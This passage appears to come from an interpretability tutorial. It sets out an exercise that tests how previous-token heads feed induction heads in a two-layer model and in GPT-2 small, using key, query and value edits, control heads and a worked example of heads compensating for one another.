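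2. Compute the Q-, K- and V-composition scores, and compare them with random orientations and with the other 11 heads in the earlier layer.
3. Run the intact model. Record the later head's attention to the induction stripe, its direct contribution to the correct token's logit, and the loss on the second copy.
4. Edit the later head's keys, then its queries, then its values, restoring the model each time. In GPT-2, make both the direct and the total edit.
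5. Repeat step 4 with a control head from the same layer as the earlier head, ideally one with outputs of similar size but little attention to the previous token.

The control matters because almost any large edit does some damage. Removing a first-layer head from GPT-2 entirely would be a poor control because every later layer could depend on it.

If the previous-token account is right, the key edit should sharply reduce attention to the stripe, and the other two edits should do little. The table gives the main possible results, assuming the control head has little effect.

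| Result | In the two-layer model | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Only the key edit lowers attention | L1H4 finds its target using L0H7's record of the previous token | L5H5 does the same with L4H11's record, directly or through the MLP in between |
| The query edit also lowers attention | L1H4 probably compares the token before the current one too | the same, or L5H5 uses position information from L4H11 |
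| The value edit lowers the correct logit | L1H4 copies part of what L0H7 wrote | L5H5 copies part of what L4H11 wrote |
| High K-composition score, but the key edit does little | other heads supply the same record, or other terms outweigh it | the same, with more heads that could supply the record |
| Attention falls sharply, but the loss barely rises | L1H10 or another head already supplies the answer | other heads already supply it, or later components react |

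Pointer arithmetic gets its position from a duplicate-token head, so the query edit here doesn't test it. A student can repeat the exercise in GPT-2 small with L3H0 as the earlier head. If editing L5H5's queries then lowers its attention, the next step is to find out whether L3H0 supplied a position or a token.

### When other heads compensate

The last two rows of the table are easy to misread as evidence that the connection is unimportant. Suppose two previous-token heads each add 8 to the score of the correct source, and 99 other sources score 0:

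| Heads removed from the keys | Score of the correct source | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 100.0% |
| Either one | 8 | 96.8% |
| Both | 0 | 1.0% |

Removing either head alone reduced performance by about 3 percentage points, while removing both reduced it by 99. The softmax output was already close to its maximum, so one head's contribution was enough. Neither head behaved differently without the other.

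Students should therefore also edit the previous-token heads as a group, then restore them one at a time. In GPT-2, the group for L5H5 includes only heads in layers 0 to 4, because heads in layer 5 or later can't affect L5H5. If removing the group still does little, the induction head probably finds its target in another way, and the duplicate-token heads' contribution to its queries is worth checking.

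Compensation for the induction head can work differently in the two models. In the two-layer model, L1H10 reads the same residual stream as L1H4 because they are in the same layer, so editing L1H4's keys can't change L1H10's output. If the loss stays low after the edit, the other heads were already making the correct prediction. In GPT-2, layers 6 to 11 read L5H5's changed output from the residual stream, so their outputs may change in a way that compensates for the edit.

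The student can distinguish these explanations by freezing later components. After editing L5H5's keys, the student runs GPT-2 once normally and once with the outputs of all later heads and MLPs, and the scale of the final LayerNorm, held at their values from the unedited model. If the loss rises by 0.1 in the normal run and by 0.5 in the frozen run, later components reduced the increase by 0.4. If it rises by 0.1 in both, they did little to compensate, and the other induction heads may already have supplied the answer. Editing the keys of all five strong induction heads together would test that.
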